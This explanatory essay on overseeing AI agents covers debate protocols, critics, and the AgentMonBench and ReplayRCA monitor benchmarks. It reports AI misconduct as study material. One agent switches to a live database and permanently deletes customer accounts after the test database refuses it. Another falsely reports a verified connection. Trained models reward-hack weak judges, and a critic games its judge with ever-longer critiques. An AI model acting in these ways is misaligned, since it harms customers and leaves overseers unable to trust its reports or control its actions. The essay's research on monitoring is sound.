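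Debate relies on the honest debater being able to find the flaw in the other side's argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how this can fail, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the debater who favours the deletion argues in 100 steps that the company's billing, support and reporting systems will keep working without the accounts. Its opponent has good reason to think that at least one step is wrong but cannot find which. If it challenges a step at random, it has perhaps a 1% chance of picking the faulty one. The judge sees a detailed argument that the opponent cannot refute, so it approves the plan. Questioning the first debater would not help, because it may not know where the flaw is either.

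Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of having to refute one. The prover must then choose an estimate and show that it is too high or too low.

In the 100-step argument, the estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%, so the judge should not accept the conclusion. The prover cannot correct any of the estimates because it doesn't know where the flaw is, so the estimator wins without finding the flaw either.

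The drawback of this protection is that a prover with a sound 100-step argument could meet the same response, and would then have to show which estimates were too low. The guarantee therefore assumes that an honest prover has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not change when the estimates contain small errors. It isn't known how many real questions have such an argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another protocol, with worst-case guarantees for a stronger standard, in which a debater's strategy is the best one whatever the other side does.

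### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Most of the newest experiments no longer hide the evidence from the judge. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judge whether each solution was correct. A critic, another copy of the strong model, could agree or disagree with the solution. They compared this setup with consultancy and scored the judge with macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on correct and wrong solutions.

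| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Gain in judge's score (points) | Judge checked for itself, without a critic | Judge checked for itself, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
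| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

(The last two columns come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.)

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's assessment instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to show which of these differences matters more, and Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis.

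Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals did not measurably change the judge's score. An overseer who wants a second opinion on one plan may therefore need only one critique. In the coding tests, adding a second consultant that argued for its own solution did not raise results to the level of debate, which suggests that debate's advantage came from criticism and not just from extra computing.

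Debate may be more useful during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge read only the solution, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Lang and colleagues predicted this pattern for evaluators who see only part of what happened. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers instead reached 77.3%.

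The critic can also learn to mislead the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a 150-word limit, which also prevents the critic from fully explaining a complicated fault. They expect debate training to produce judge-hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

### Human judges after a debate

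Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 non-expert judges. Each judge chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development, such as mirror life, then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

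| | Right beforehand | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 53 of 92 (57.6%) |
| Consultancy | 41 of 80 (51.3%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |

(The counts are inferred from the published percentages.)

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but 42% of judges still chose the false statement, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In groups this small, chance could also explain the difference between 57.6% and 48.8%. Combining judges' votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Judges who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, so confidence was some guide to accuracy here, though it had been little guide when programmers reviewed silent defects.

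Weaker models did less well as judges. When the models had no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after a debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this fall was not statistically significant. An organisation could therefore not assume that debate would work equally well with people and with one of these models as the judge.

### What a critic has to see

The debater that named account 5512 could do so only because it had access to the company's payment and login records, and a critic with access to fewer records would have found less evidence.

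| What the critic can see | What it can establish about the account deletion |
|---|---|
| The company's request and the agent's summary | The company asked about customer accounts, but the agent wrote about test accounts |
| The exact tool call as well | The call reaches the live database, and the deletion is permanent |
| The action log as well | The agent first tried the test database, which refused the connection |
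| The customer records as well | 212 of the matching accounts have a paid subscription |

A critic that sees only the summary can find contradictions within it or between it and the request. If the summary mentions a database without naming it, the critic can ask which one the agent means, but it cannot recover that fact or any other that the summary leaves out. A company that buys a better model to review its agent's summaries will therefore still miss most omissions unless the model can read the log. FaithDetector needs the same access, because it compares completion reports with the record of work.

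Giving a critic the whole log also exposes it to any instructions that an attacker has planted in tool results. Anthropic withholds tool results from auto mode's classifier, but a critic that reads them needs some other protection.

### AgentMonBench and its three test sets

A monitor with access to a log may still miss the decisive entry among hundreds of routine ones. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to measure how well models pick out the decisions that a user should verify. It has three sets of 100 examples, all from software work.

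| Test set | How Sun and colleagues made it | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | They deleted 484 requirements from project documents and left the code alone | Important choices in the code that the document no longer covers |
| SilentSwap | They changed five documented behaviours in each project, so that the existing tests still passed | Code that no longer does what the document describes |
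| FeedbackTrace | They cut real coding sessions off just before the user objected to something | The decision that the user was about to object to |

FeedbackTrace is closest to an overseer's situation, but it is easier in one way because the monitor's instructions state that every session contains such a decision. It also covers only decisions that some user noticed.

Sun and colleagues also propose a way of arranging the record for the monitor, which they call an evidence-grounded behavior graph. An ordinary program builds it, without a language model:

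1. It splits the record into pieces of evidence, each with its own identifier. A tool call and its result form one piece, and so does each paragraph the agent wrote.
2. It groups pieces that belong to the same activity into a "behavior", which consists of what the user demanded, what the agent did and how the agent responded.
3. It groups related behaviors by task and links the groups where the record explicitly connects them.

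The monitor reads this arrangement and writes a finding that states what the agent decided, why it matters and what the user should confirm. The finding must cite one or two pieces of evidence by identifier, and software checks that they exist. In the account-deletion case, a good finding would be that the agent switched to the live database after the test database refused the connection, that this put customers' accounts at risk, and that the company should confirm the switch. It would cite the refused call and the call that followed. An overseer could check both in less than a minute.

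### Decisions that monitors missed

Monitors still missed a great deal. On FeedbackTrace, the score for identifying the right decision runs from 0 to 1, with half marks for a partial match. The best of eight models scored 0.52 with the graph, and scores without it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Averaged over three models, the share of findings that cited at least one correct piece of evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The graph raised the share in the longest third to 53%.

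A separate test measured false alarms. Three monitors each judged 50 sessions that contained a decision the user needed to know about and 50 that did not. The last column gives the likelihood ratio when the monitor raises no alarm. A ratio of 1 would mean that the lack of an alarm provides no evidence about whether the session contained such a decision.

| Monitor | Record | Sessions rightly flagged, of 50 | False alarms, of 50 | Likelihood ratio of silence |
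|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw | 45 | 44 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Graph | 47 | 42 | 0.38 |
| Kimi K3 | Raw | 25 | 20 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K3 | Graph | 29 | 15 | 0.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw | 23 | 18 | 0.84 |
| GLM-5.3 | Graph | 27 | 8 | 0.55 |

When any of these monitors read the raw record and raised no flag, the odds of an undisclosed decision fell by only about a sixth. They fell further with the graph. If 5% of sessions contained such a decision, 4.3% of the sessions that GLM-5.3 cleared from the raw record would still contain one, compared with 2.8% with the graph. Luna's better ratio is based on only three missed sessions, and a monitor that flags 42 harmless sessions out of 50 would soon cause the fatigue it is supposed to reduce.

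Sun and colleagues traced the failures of three monitors that used the graph and found that most occurred with the relevant entries in view. This was true of every failure on FeedbackTrace and roughly 70–80% of failures on the other two test sets. So although a monitor needs access to the log, it can read the decisive entry and still fail to identify its significance.

Sun and colleagues also connected the graph to OpenAI's Codex agent and had the agent review its own work before reporting it. In one case, four checks of an outside service had passed. During the review, the agent found that the responses came from a stored copy and that it had made no live request, so it withdrew its claim to have verified the connection. In the run without the review, it reported success. Sun and colleagues ran five such cases, each once with the review and once without, so the results show only that this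 kind of correction is possible.

### Intervening before an irreversible action

AgentMonBench tests whether a monitor can identify a decision, but to prevent the account deletion, the monitor would also have to act before the call runs. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests this in a simulated online shop, where agents handle tasks such as refunds and product recalls. A supervising model receives the run so far and the pending action before each refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the task is complete. It can allow the action or replace it with another, but it can intervene only once per run and is not told whether the run will fail.

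The researchers could restore the simulation to any earlier state, so they measured what each intervention achieved by running the agent on from that point:

effect = success rate after the replacement action − success rate after the agent's original action

The agent was run five times with each correction and five times with its own version of the corrected step. The second success rate was subtracted from the first because an agent sometimes recovers on a second try without help. In one failed run, the agent's email to a customer about compensation was missing or incomplete. Several models that reviewed the run rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with once in five with its own version. Another model changed a refund instead, and success fell from three in five to none.

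In the live test, five supervisors watched 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success.

| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs, of 62 | Gain in success on those 62 runs (points) | Intervened in successful runs, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 32.9 | 8 |
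| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 30.6 | 3 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, but even the best rescued fewer than half. In most of the remaining failures, therefore, the supervisor had intervened too early, too late or with the wrong correction. Refusing an action is easier than correcting it, but this test did not measure refusals.

A model that could explain a failure afterwards could not always prevent it during the run. When GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the same 62 runs afterwards, knowing that they had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 points when it intervened live. Its live interventions tended to come early, and 81% of them made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, instead of correcting the pending action. The agent could then repeat its mistake later. Of the four models tested both ways, only Sol showed a significant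 gap.

These results come from one simulated business, and the agents were small models making honest mistakes. Most of the successful runs came from an agent that produced none of the failures, so supervisors might have told successes from failures by recognising that agent's style. Canale and Soulis looked for signs of this and found none, but did not run a version with equal numbers of failures and successes from each agent.

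### Who checks the monitor

An overseer can check a monitor's alarm by opening the log entry it cites. If the monitor raises no alarm, the overseer would have to read the whole log to confirm that it missed nothing. Overseers therefore need to test in advance how often the monitor misses faults, either by planting known faults and counting how many it reports or by replaying failures, as Canale and Soulis did. Elasky and colleagues suggest a similar audit before anybody relies on a critic, to test whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

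A second monitor adds little if it has the same blind spots as the first, just as the extra signers added little at Bybit. Two copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and both sides were the same model in the debates run by Kenton and by Carro.

Carro and colleagues compared panels of model judges. They gave roughly half of each panel a false belief about the topic and let the judges deliberate after a debate. In panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models and given varied personas, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during deliberation. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. Judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones in the uniform panels, while the reverse was true in the mixed panels. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference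 to final accuracy.

Different models fail on partly different cases. In ReplayRCA's after-the-fact test, the best single model's corrections led to success 55.8% of the time. Choosing the most successful correction for each run would have raised this to 72.3%, although an overseer could not know in advance which one to choose. Every model failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 runs.

Researchers who evaluate monitors face the same problem. Sun and colleagues used two models from different developers, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, to grade the monitors' findings. On FeedbackTrace, GLM-5.2 counted fewer failures than Qwen3.7-Max for all three monitors in the failure analysis. The gap was 7 or 8 failures for the two monitors from other developers and 11 for GLM-5.3, which is from GLM-5.2's own family. The difference between these gaps is too small to establish favouritism, but it would not have been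 visible with only one grader.

Using models from several developers does not help when all of them lack the same fact. If nothing in the company's records shows that customers billed annually log in once a year, every monitor may accept "no login for 90 days" as a sensible definition of an unused account. Somebody who knows the customers would have to write that fact down where the monitors can read it.
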